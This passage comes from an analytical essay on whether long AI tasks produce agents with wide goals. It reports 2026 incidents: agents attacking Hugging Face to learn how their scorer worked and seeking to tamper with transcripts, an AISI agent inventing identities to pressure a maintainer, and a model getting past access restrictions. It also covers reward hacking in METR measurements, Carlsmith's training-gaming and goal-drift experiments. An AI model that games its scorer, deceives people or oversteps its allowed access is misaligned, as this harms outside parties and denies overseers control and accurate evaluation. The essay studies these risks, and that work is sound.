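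This became a practical question after the incidents of July 2026. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour in such cases, and whether the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause. Without those answers, it is hard to know whether ordinary training mostly prevents such behaviour or helps to produce it.

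### The scorer as part of the footprint

A closed task can also widen without the agent needing more resources. An agent that does well in training might aim at the work itself or at getting a good score for it. Whether training instils lasting goals of either kind is a separate matter, but the two goals have different footprints. The score depends on

finished work + scorer's code + records the scorer reads + people who can change the verdict → recorded score

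Only the first item matters for the work itself. The scorer runs on a machine, people wrote it, and papers, logs and other companies' files may contain information about it. An agent that wants a high score may therefore benefit from influencing or learning about things outside the task description.

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and submit a secret string as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a shared channel, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on OpenAI's transcripts and six days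 on its premises.

The agents apparently carried out the attack more to understand how the scorer worked than to steal answers. Many of the agents had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. They already had a way to produce the required strings, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any string they had not obtained as intended. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show how this supposed check worked.

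The agents mistakenly believed that a transcript check affected their success. An accurate causal diagram of ExploitGym would have left out that check, along with any reason to attack another company for information about it. Agents act on what they think their success depends on, so a narrow causal footprint protects outsiders only if the agents know it is narrow.

Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 20% of the agents in their data set showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The evidence for motive comes largely from reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which may not fully explain why they acted.

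A desire for a good score doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results could help others. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Cotra said in a September interview that the agents often tried to increase their knowledge and freedom of action without a specific idea of how this would help them cheat. That behaviour is closer to what Bostrom's argument about resources describes than to ordinary reward hacking.

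The investigation also casts doubt on budgets as a safeguard. When agents wanted volunteers for a risky experiment, they often looked for others with little budget left for their own tasks. A budget limits how long an agent can run, but an agent that has nearly used it up has less to lose by taking a risk. Budgets may therefore also need a penalty that still matters on an agent's last step.

### What persistence led to elsewhere

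The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on one of two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

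The challenge was closed, since success depended on solving a simulated network. But the agent acted as if a stranger's opinion of a code change could help it succeed, which gave it a reason to deceive the stranger. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence and partly to its own set-up. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Some misconfigured prompts also led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge.

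This partly supports the view that agents become more willing to break rules when they are stuck. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to succeed as intended. AISI is also unsure when, or whether, the agent understood that its actions affected the real world. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, the incident is better evidence of confusion about where the workspace ended than of willingness to deceive real people.

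OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes further cases from limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. In one, the model had to improve the training of a small language model on a public benchmark. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, and published the result. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants built on it in several later record-setting entries.

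Here the model had already made its improvement, so it didn't need outside resources or a way to fool the scorer. It seems to have treated publication as part of the task. OpenAI intended the job to be closed, but it became open because a second document described it differently. The later records are within the agent's reach but not its goal's footprint, since the submission was complete whether or not anybody copied it.

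After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that follows entire runs. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after restoring access. These results are encouraging, but they cover one model in limited use, and the attack on Hugging Face happened only a week before OpenAI published the post.

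### Three time horizons for one model

Agents that aim at the scorer also make it harder to say how long their tasks are. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that later took part in both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's runs. It detected reward hacks and other forbidden strategies, which it calls cheating, more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same scaffold. The result depends enormously on what one does with the cheating runs:

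| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The top figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the bottom one is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The two differ by a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. At METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, the choice of how to count cheating changes the result by the equivalent of about 20 months of progress.

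Counting cheating as success gives the agent's horizon for satisfying the scorer by any means, while counting it as failure gives its horizon for doing the work as intended when it chooses its own approach. The second figure may understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

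METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concludes from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model is not far beyond the state of the art in software and research. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so even the standard figure partly depends on how METR describes its tasks.

The low and high figures lead to different conclusions about footprints. An agent that can do 270 hours of a programmer's work on one machine may just be very capable and have a narrow goal. If an agent gets the same score by finding weaknesses in the evaluation, its success depends on how people built and protected that evaluation. A chart that counted every pass as a success would show both as growth in task length.

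### Whether length itself makes this more common

There is good reason to expect length to have some effect because, as OpenAI points out, a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do something its operators don't want. If every action has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is about 1% in a run of 100 actions and 63% in a run of 10,000. The relevant length here is the number of actions, which may grow more slowly than human task time or even fall as agents become more efficient.

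Long runs may also raise the risk of each action. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. This is the most direct evidence here that length itself raises risk, but it suggests that developers can reduce the effect without making tasks shorter.

A longer task can also make it worthwhile to acquire resources before starting. Suppose an agent could spend k hours getting more computing power, which would then let it work m times as fast. If the remaining work would otherwise take T hours of running time, the detour saves time only when

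k + T/m < T, or T > k × m / (m − 1)

If an agent needs five hours to double its speed, doing so saves time only when more than ten hours of work remain, so an agent with an hour left has no reason to try. Bostrom's argument is therefore stronger for long closed tasks, although the same calculation applies to renting computers with permission.

Capability and access matter too, and the evidence for them is easier to read. Earlier OpenAI models gave up on publishing the benchmark result when the restrictions stopped them, whereas the newer one kept going. In AISI's runs, seven models worked on the same two networks, but nearly all of the unsanctioned actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5:

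| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The challenge's length can't explain that difference, since the models faced the same pair of networks. But AISI says that most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left online. The nine runs are therefore not independent, so 9 in 43 can't be taken as Mythos 5's general rate of misbehaviour.

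The agent in AISI's case could not have contacted a maintainer without internet access. But access canAlso depend on capability. In the Hugging Face incident, it was partly a result of what the agents could do, because they obtained connections that OpenAI had not meant them to have.

Difficulty is the hardest factor to separate from length. Agents fail more often on long tasks, and failure gives them a reason to look for another way to pass. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* puts cheating at 16% or more of successful runs on tasks of at least eight hours. Even if the rate on short tasks were much lower, the difference might be due to the long tasks' difficulty rather than their length. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym have no human completion time, yet they suggest that being stuck can be enough to give an agent a reason to attack the scorer.

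None of these investigations varied length alone. A study that did would use the same model, tools and instructions on tasks of different lengths, hold the chance of honest success equal, and compare violations per run and per action. If longer runs only provide more opportunities for violations, the rate per action should stay the same. If agents forget their instructions, that rate should rise as a run goes on. If being stuck is the main cause, violations should cluster after failed attempts in both short and long tasks. The count would have to include violations that agents conceal, which is difficult because, as METR warns, a future model that appears to misbehave less may only have learned to evade detection.

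## Whether doing long tasks well requires or produces goals of wide scope

Many of the agents in the July incidents kept going where a less persistent program would have stopped. Persistence is useful in a long task, but some people also take it as a sign that an agent wants something. The argument's fourth premise is that systems which do wide-footprint tasks well acquire goals that depend on the world in the same way. This could be true for two reasons, and different evidence bears on each. It may be impossible to do long tasks well without such goals, or training on long tasks may produce them whether or not the tasks need them.

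### Hitting a target through obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of anything like desires are "more-or-less the same fact". In his sense, an AI wants an outcome if it achieves it from many starting points and despite many obstacles, and he makes no claim about inner feelings. A good chess program wants checkmate in this sense, because it wins whatever its opponent plays. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

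The argument starts from how hard it is to plan a long project in full. Suppose a project consists of 20 successive experiments with three possible results each. A complete plan would need a branch for every sequence of results, or 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) branches. The agent therefore has to decide what to do as results arrive. If it switched targets after each surprise, it would rarely reach its original one. So an agent that reaches distant targets must keep adjusting its actions to head towards them, which is what Soares calls wanting.

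Soares adds a second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument: an AI may not want what its developers trained it to pursue. Humans evolved to want good meals and admiring friends because these used to lead to more descendants, yet humans invented birth control. An AI might likewise pursue various things that went along with good scores in training. If its developers then tried to shut it down, they would be another obstacle to getting those things.

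The long tasks he has in mind are large, novel engineering projects, which are not much like METR's tasks. His explanation depends on a world that is big, partly unobserved and full of surprises. An agent that steers such a world into a chosen state has a goal with a wide footprint almost by definition. In a closed task, the surprises mostly come from inside the workspace, so the same reasoning supports only the conclusion that the agent wants the workspace to be a certain way.

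### Persistence within a task and wants beyond it

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under the post that language-model agents already adapt to obstacles. When asked how to get X, an agent proposes ways to do so and changes them when they fail. Nobody disputes this, but he thinks this kind of wanting isn't the kind that matters for safety. A better test is to ask the same system how to get Y, and see whether it applies its skill at working out which actions lead to which results to Y or keeps working for X because it wants X.

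Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants, so a want that a new prompt can replace doesn't support them. Christiano thinks Soares's argument gets most of its force from switching between two meanings of "want". One reader replied that a want people can see and change is still a want, and that we should settle whether long tasks come with wants before asking whether people can control them. That seems a fair defence of the post's title, but the warning about shutdown depends on a want that remains after the operator has withdrawn the task.

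A long debugging job shows how much the two meanings can differ. Suppose a database occasionally loses a record, and an agent must repair it so that a replay of one recorded day's traffic ends with every record in place. The job would take a person 100 hours. The agent works on its own copy of the code, and each repair exposes another fault, 60 in all. If the agent had a 2% chance of giving up or starting on something else at each fault, it would finish only 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). To finish 90% of the time, it would need to reduce that chance to about 0.18%. Soares is therefore right that longer jobs require more persistence.

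The footprint, however, is the same at the sixtieth fault as at the first. It contains the code, the recorded traffic, the machine and whoever could stop the job, but not the customers who will use the database next month. To apply Christiano's test, the company could tell the agent the next morning that it is dropping the database and wants the code deleted. If the agent deletes the code as readily as it repaired it, its persistence belonged to the job. If it delays or hides a copy, it wants something that has outlasted the job, and that want may have a much wider footprint. (A persistent agent can also leave the workspace to finish a closed task, as happened in July, so a narrow goal doesn't guarantee narrow means.)

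Even a task judged by its outcome may not need an agent with a matching goal. Joe Carlsmith, in his report on scheming AIs, imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. Their AI cares only about the reward it gets for the next steps it suggests, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise good steps but not think of them, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead towards the billion. The AI can therefore help with a plan that depends on a year of events in the world, even though its own goal depends only on what one person thinks of its latest suggestion. It does have an incentive to control that opinion. If the person is easy to fool, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, which is bad but quite different from plans for a takeover.

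He also lists reasons for doubt. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may not be able to limit an AI to short-term goals. Somebody could fairly easily turn an AI with short-term goals into a long-term optimiser, and companies that train for long-term goals directly might get better results. These are good reasons to expect that some developers will build agents with wide goals, but they don't show that long tasks require such goals, at least where someone can check the steps.

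### Trading agents that keep or lose their goals

Soares's argument implies that agents will get better at keeping to a goal as they get better at long tasks. Christiano's objection raises the further question of whether they give up that goal when somebody changes their instructions. Experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions, provide some evidence on both points.

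Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains an agent's standing instructions, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one goal at the expense of the other. During 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails from stakeholders nudged the agent towards the opposite goal but never ordered it to change. The drift score is

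drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Averaged over 20 runs, agents with a plain instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those with an instruction to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift considerably.

Arike and colleagues also had agents pursue profits for up to 64 quarters as a means of reducing emissions later. They were looking for early signs of intrinsification, where an agent adopts a means, such as making money, as a permanent goal. A narrow task could produce a wide goal this way, since money helps with almost everything. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never kept buying the wrong stocks after the profit phase, but when that phase was longest and pressure was added, it failed to sell many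 of the ones it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

Imitation of their own recent behaviour seems to explain the agents' drift better than a new desire for money. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, most agents drifted much less. When they cleared an agent's past messages but kept its holdings, longer profit phases stopped increasing drift. Arike and colleagues treat part of this evidence as only suggestive. An agent that imitates its past behaviour can drift towards any goal, and nothing about imitation makes it more likely to drift towards goals that depend on more of the world.

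Drift need not keep growing with the length of a run either. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' behaviour diverged from a reference that kept to the goal, in rewriting tasks and when models played users. The divergence levelled off, and did so at a lower level when models were reminded of the goal. To illustrate, if each turn preserves 80% of the existing drift and adds 0.1, drift settles at 0.1 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. A reminder that halves the amount added each turn also halves that level.

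Newer models keep to their goals much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, every model except the old GPT-4o mini showed no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But many were less reliable when they took over from another agent. After 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning largely continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. This weakness could matter a good deal in practice, because long projects often pass from one agent to another.

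Menon and colleagues also ran something close to Christiano's test. Each model pursued profits for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, the hardest models to push off course, were therefore also among the easiest to redirect. If their persistence had come from a goal of their own, we would expect them to have resisted the new instruction.

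This is only modest evidence against the idea that persistence comes with goals that are hard to change. The run lasted 25 steps in a toy market, and both goals came from a prompt. Goals instilled by training might be harder to change with a prompt. The models that failed to switch goals also may not have noticed the change, because the researchers edited the original instructions instead of sending a new message.

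### What a reward can depend on

Training could still produce wide goals that the tasks themselves don't need. Whether it does depends partly on which events can affect the reward. An event can affect the reward only if it happens before the training process computes the reward and leaves a trace that the scorer reads. If an agent writes code for an hour and a program then runs tests on it, the score can't depend on whether users like the software next year, or on anything during that hour that leaves no trace for the program to read.

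This limits the pressure that training can apply, but it doesn't remove every concern about later events. Suppose an agent chooses whichever option has the higher value of

reward now + w × value later

where w is how much it cares about what happens after the episode. Option A brings a reward of 10 and nothing later. Option B brings a reward of 8 and a later value of 5. The agent prefers B if w is above 0.4, which costs it two points of reward, so training pushes w down. Once w is below 0.4 the agent chooses A, and this choice gives training no reason to reduce w any further. If w ended up at 0.1, the agent would look indifferent to the future in training. In use, it could still give up a reward of 10 for something worth 1,000 later.

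An agent could even keep a large w if it realised that it was in training and chose A to protect its goals from being changed. Researchers call this training-gaming. Training then fails to correct the goal, because the agent's behaviour gets the maximum score.

### Longer episodes

Carlsmith considers episodes that last a month, so that training punishes an agent for ignoring consequences that arrive four weeks after it acts. If that agent cares about its reward, it has an incentive to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would pay off within the month. An agent with five-minute episodes would have no incentive to support a plan that took weeks. Longer episodes can therefore directly extend how far ahead an agent's goals reach, up to the length of the episode.

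Training on longer tasks doesn't directly push a model's goals beyond the period over which it is rewarded. Training can't punish a model for neglecting the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion, and a model that gave up reward this month for the sake of those galaxies would score worse. Unless the model is gaming its training, this argument applies whether the period is five minutes or a year.

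Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a goal may consist of many habits, beliefs and patterns of attention rather than a single setting that training can switch. A model trained on longer episodes would be more used to thinking about distant consequences and know more about them, so less would have to change before it cared about the far future. He also has a hazy intuition, which he admits he can't justify, that a model used to planning a year ahead is more likely to drop the time limit altogether. Appealing to simplicity doesn't obviously help, because "five minutes" may be no simpler a limit than "a month".

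Carlsmith's point about habits seems to apply more to some long episodes than to others. A month of debugging gives a model practice at predicting how a change to one file will affect another, while a month of running a shop gives it practice at predicting customers, rivals and the owner, the kind of people a goal with a wide footprint would depend on. If so, longer closed tasks should add less to the risk than longer tasks judged by their outcome, though he doesn't draw this distinction.

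Developers could also try to instil long-term goals with short episodes. A company that wants an agent to raise its profits over a year can't easily train it on year-long episodes, since each round of feedback would take a year. It could instead reward short-term behaviour according to an estimate of whether that behaviour will lead to profit. The agent may then end up caring about profit or only about the estimate. If it cares about profit, the developers have deliberately created a goal that extends beyond the episode.

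Carlsmith worries that developers may not know exactly which goal they have given an AI. A reviewer might be able to tell that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years, but not whether it will also seriously harm others. Training on the reviewer's estimate would then reward a harmless long-term goal and a harmful one equally.

Some training already aims to make models care about the distant future. Carlsmith notes that a developer who trains a model to refuse help with a bomb wants it to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. People may want a model to have a wide goal of this kind, so width alone doesn't make a goal dangerous.

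### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that long-term goals would bring AI systems little advantage. They call a goal short-term if it produces something people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over a decade, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. This distinction is close to the one between closed and outcome-judged tasks. On their definition, even the port of Bun served a short-term goal.

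They accept that somebody may build a powerful AI with long-term goals. But they argue that humans would lose control to such an AI only if it were much more powerful than people working with short-term AIs. They doubt it would be, because the further ahead one looks, the harder the future is to predict, until an elaborate model does no better than a simple rule, as with the weather. Extra intelligence should therefore help an engineer more than a chief executive. As evidence, they cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, while doctors averaged 7.4 despite earning only a third as much.

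Barak and Edelman also point out that reinforcement learning gets less feedback as the wait for a reward grows. If each step had a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of ten-step attempts would avoid dead ends, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts would. They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and argue that a long-term goal will reliably emerge from such training only if it goes along with the objective.

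An AI programmer that is rewarded each time its code passes the tests might later write the tests too. It could then, in principle, write a faulty test, accept a low score today and collect easy rewards from then on. Barak and Edelman think it would not, because training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded the total. They find the same pattern in GPT-3, which could raise its total score by repeating "blah" forever, since each "blah" is easy to predict once the text contains enough of them. GPT-3 doesn't do this, because its training scored one prediction at a time.

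Christiano replied to this essay too. He agrees that AI will probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions, but he gives almost no weight to the army scores. He argues that executives also need experience and abilities that such tests miss, and that their high pay, if anything, suggests that ability matters a lot in their jobs. More importantly, he thinks scarce feedback makes AI systems worse at skills that only long-run results can test, but doesn't stop them from pursuing long-run goals. Language models have learned a good deal about how events unfold over years just from predicting the next piece of text. A capable model could use that knowledge to judge which actions lead to distant results, and a little further training might be enough to make it pursue those results.

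He also describes how developers could lengthen an agent's goals by accident. Suppose a company scores a programming agent on how its code performs in the first hour after release, including what users report. This tests the code better than reading it does, but it also rewards an agent that tampers with the logs or fakes the reports. Christiano made a guess, which he called wild, that there was a 40% chance of such tampering becoming a significant problem if developers kept using much the same techniques. Suppose the company discovers some of the tampering weeks later and trains the agent not to repeat it. The agent may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would discover within weeks. In the second case, its success depends on what people find out long after the first hour, so the company has in effect lengthened the episode.

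Christiano worries that a company can quickly train an agent until any problem common enough to affect profits is no longer visible. He is answering the objection that tampering would hurt the company that uses the agent, so the company would notice and take it seriously. He agrees that the company would probably notice.

Barak and Edelman make a good case that useful AI doesn't require goals of wide scope, and the long closed tasks of 2026 fit their picture of the AI engineer. Their case is weaker against the claim that training produces such goals anyway. The AI programmer in their example is never punished for problems discovered after a task ends, but real developers have strong reason to punish those. Their doubts about reinforcement learning are also dated, since it had achieved little outside games when they wrote and developers now use it extensively. However, developers mostly use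 it on work that a program can check, which is the short-term training Barak and Edelman predicted.

### From single steps to long runs

Christiano's reply assumes that short-term training can lead an AI to pursue distant ends. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) includes a small experiment that bears on this assumption. The researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Training scored each model only on predicting the next step from a given position. The researchers then let the models take many steps in a row, each starting where the last one ended.

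Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, so training on single steps can produce behaviour that heads for a distant target. But the example steps came from a program that was always heading for that target, so the long-run aim was already in the data. The experiment doesn't show that a model would extend its aims beyond anything in its training. The goal-drift studies don't show this either, because they change prompts and past messages but not the training. Whether real agents' goals extend further as their episodes get longer is still mostly a matter of argument.

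The main part of *The Hot Mess of AI* tests whether models fail consistently or erratically. Hägele and colleagues gave models the same problem at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it picks the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. They measure incoherence as variance divided by total error, so a model with an error of 0.20, of which 0.15 is variance, is 75% incoherent. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal should have low incoherence.

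The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Long attempts were more incoherent than short attempts at the same problem, although their average scores were similar, so the pattern was not just due to harder problems taking longer. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the evidence for the second result was less clear.

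These results count against both claims, though not very strongly. An agent that needed a single stable goal for long work, or acquired one from training, should fail in a consistent direction. But the measure describes failures, and an agent could have a steady aim whenever it succeeds and still make scattered mistakes when it fails. A candidate who badly wants to win an election, for example, makes different mistakes from one day to the next. The problems were also all closed, so the experiments couldn't have detected a goal concerning anything outside them.

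Hägele and colleagues note that random errors usually build up over a long run unless something corrects them, which could even support Soares's view. If agents now succeed at tasks that take people 12 hours, something must be correcting their errors, and Soares uses "wanting" to mean returning to the target after each mistake. This is again evidence that agents persist within the task.

Hägele and colleagues expect the balance between random errors and errors caused by the objective to change where developers reward the wrong thing. They believe the scoring in their tasks matched what people wanted. If it hadn't, greater capability could reduce the random errors and bring the model closer to the objective it was scored on, until most of the remaining error came from that objective. An agent rewarded for increasing a shop's monthly sales could then become less erratic and more reliable at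 doing so, including in ways the owner never wanted.

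## Which long tasks buyers will pay agents to do

Developers will train agents to raise a shop's monthly sales only if somebody wants to buy them. The shop's owner can order parts of the job, such as a faster checkout page, new product descriptions and a table of rivals' prices, and check each part herself. Each agent then has a closed task, and she remains responsible for total sales. Or she can give one agent a sales target, a budget and access to the shop, in which case reaching the agent's goal depends on shoppers, rivals and couriers. The argument's fifth premise is that buyers will reward agents that take responsibility for the outcome. If that is right, companies would have a reason to build agents with wide goals deliberately, even if long tasks never produce such goals by accident.

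### What buyers want in the end

A closed task is worth paying for only because someone expects it to contribute to an outcome they value, such as sales for a firm or a cure for a patient. A shop, for example, wants a good checkout page to increase sales. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people, as METR points out, and no algorithm can score how well those interactions go.

Cheap closed work has so far produced less of what buyers want than one might expect. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

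A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast, everything else that goes into a release took as long as before, and coding had taken a share s of the total time. Then

(1 − s) + s / 2.8 = 1 / 1.3

which gives s ≈ 0.36. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The true share is uncertain, since 180% was the largest increase and more activity isn't the same as faster work. But a buyer in this position would gain more from an agent that took over some of the other work than from a better programmer. Some of that work is closed too, such as testing, while some involves finding out what users want.

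McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found a similar gap between use and results. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Buyers may be frustrated with agents that do only parts of a job, or they may need more time to reorganise their work. A survey of this kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

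Closed work also takes up the buyer's time, because someone has to specify and check each piece. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. At $150 an hour, a ten-hour task would cost $1,500 for a person and about $45 for an agent. If the buyer's time is also worth $150 an hour, spending one hour on instructions and checking costs more than three times as much as the agent. A brief that took less of the buyer's time could therefore save more money than a cheaper model would.

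The philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that agents' costs will grow faster than their time horizons. Agents would stay as competitive with people as they are now if task length and cost both tripled each year, but would become less competitive if cost grew faster. Redwood Research finds that the 3% has not risen as models have improved. If it rose to 30%, the agent in the example would cost $450, and the buyer's attention would no longer be the main expense.

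Some researchers expect agents to take on responsibilities with no natural end. In *Work Agents*, a survey of agents for office and research work, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish work that ends on delivery from responsibility that stays open while other people respond and new events arrive. They treat sustained delegation as one of the field's next frontiers. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) similarly proposes that robots progress from single movements to whole tasks, then workflows, then standing roles such as looking after a household's breakfast. These research plans don't show what customers will pay for. A standing role can also have a narrow causal footprint, as when an agent has to keep two databases consistent.

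### Why closed work is easier to sell

Sales figures are a poor guide to whether an agent did well. Suppose that 5% of a shop's visitors buy something and that a better agent would raise this to 5.5%. A standard rule of thumb for the number of visitors needed to test each version is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the share who buy and δ is the difference the owner wants to detect. This gives about 30,000 visitors for each agent. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day would need two months to compare them. If the owner tries the agents one after the other, a holiday or a rival's sale could also account for the difference.

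Buyers and sellers may also disagree about responsibility. If an agent raises sales by promising impossible delivery times, the losses appear weeks later, and the contract has to specify who pays for them. With a closed task, the buyer can inspect the work before anybody relies on it. This doesn't settle every question of liability, but it makes clear to both parties when the buyer accepted the work.

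Closed tasks are also much easier to train on. A program can check and score an attempt within minutes, and developers can restart the same task thousands of times. If 1,000 copies of an agent each take an hour to attempt a programming task, training collects about 24,000 scores a day. If each copy instead runs a shop for a month, training collects 1,000 scores a month, and nobody can restore the customers to their original state for another attempt. Developers who want rapid improvement therefore have a strong reason to sell what they can train agents to do, at least at first.

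Research is a good comparison because some of it gives quick results and some doesn't. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks, each limited to 40 hours on one advanced chip. A separate agent wrote all the code. Compared with the best human expert on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score 2.3 times as efficiently (interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about one-thirtieth as much. The tasks required judgment, but a program could score the results, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback.

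Agents did much worse when success was harder to recognise. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes an experiment in which agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and each left more than half of its budget for running models unspent. There were only two attempts, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Even so, a buyer would get far better value from the tasks in *TasteVal*.

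### Paying for what one can measure

Employers faced much the same choice long before they had AI agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker who chooses how much effort to put into each part of a job. The employer sees only a noisy measure of that effort.

The model is simplest when a job has one part. Let the worker's effort t produce a value of t for the employer and cost the worker ct²/2. The employer sees x = t + e, where e is luck with variance σ², and pays a fixed amount plus α for each unit of x. The worker stops when another unit of effort costs as much as it earns, so t = α/c. The two parties' combined gain is the value of the work, minus the cost of the effort, minus the cost of making the worker bear risk:

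α/c − α²/(2c) − ½ r α² σ²

Here r measures how much the worker dislikes risk. The best rate of pay for results is therefore

α = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²)

If r × c × σ² is 0.25, the worker should receive 80% of the value of each extra unit. If σ², the variance due to luck, is 16 times as large, the product rises to 4 and the worker's share falls to 20%. In this version of the theory, noisy outcomes are a reason to pay mostly a fixed wage.

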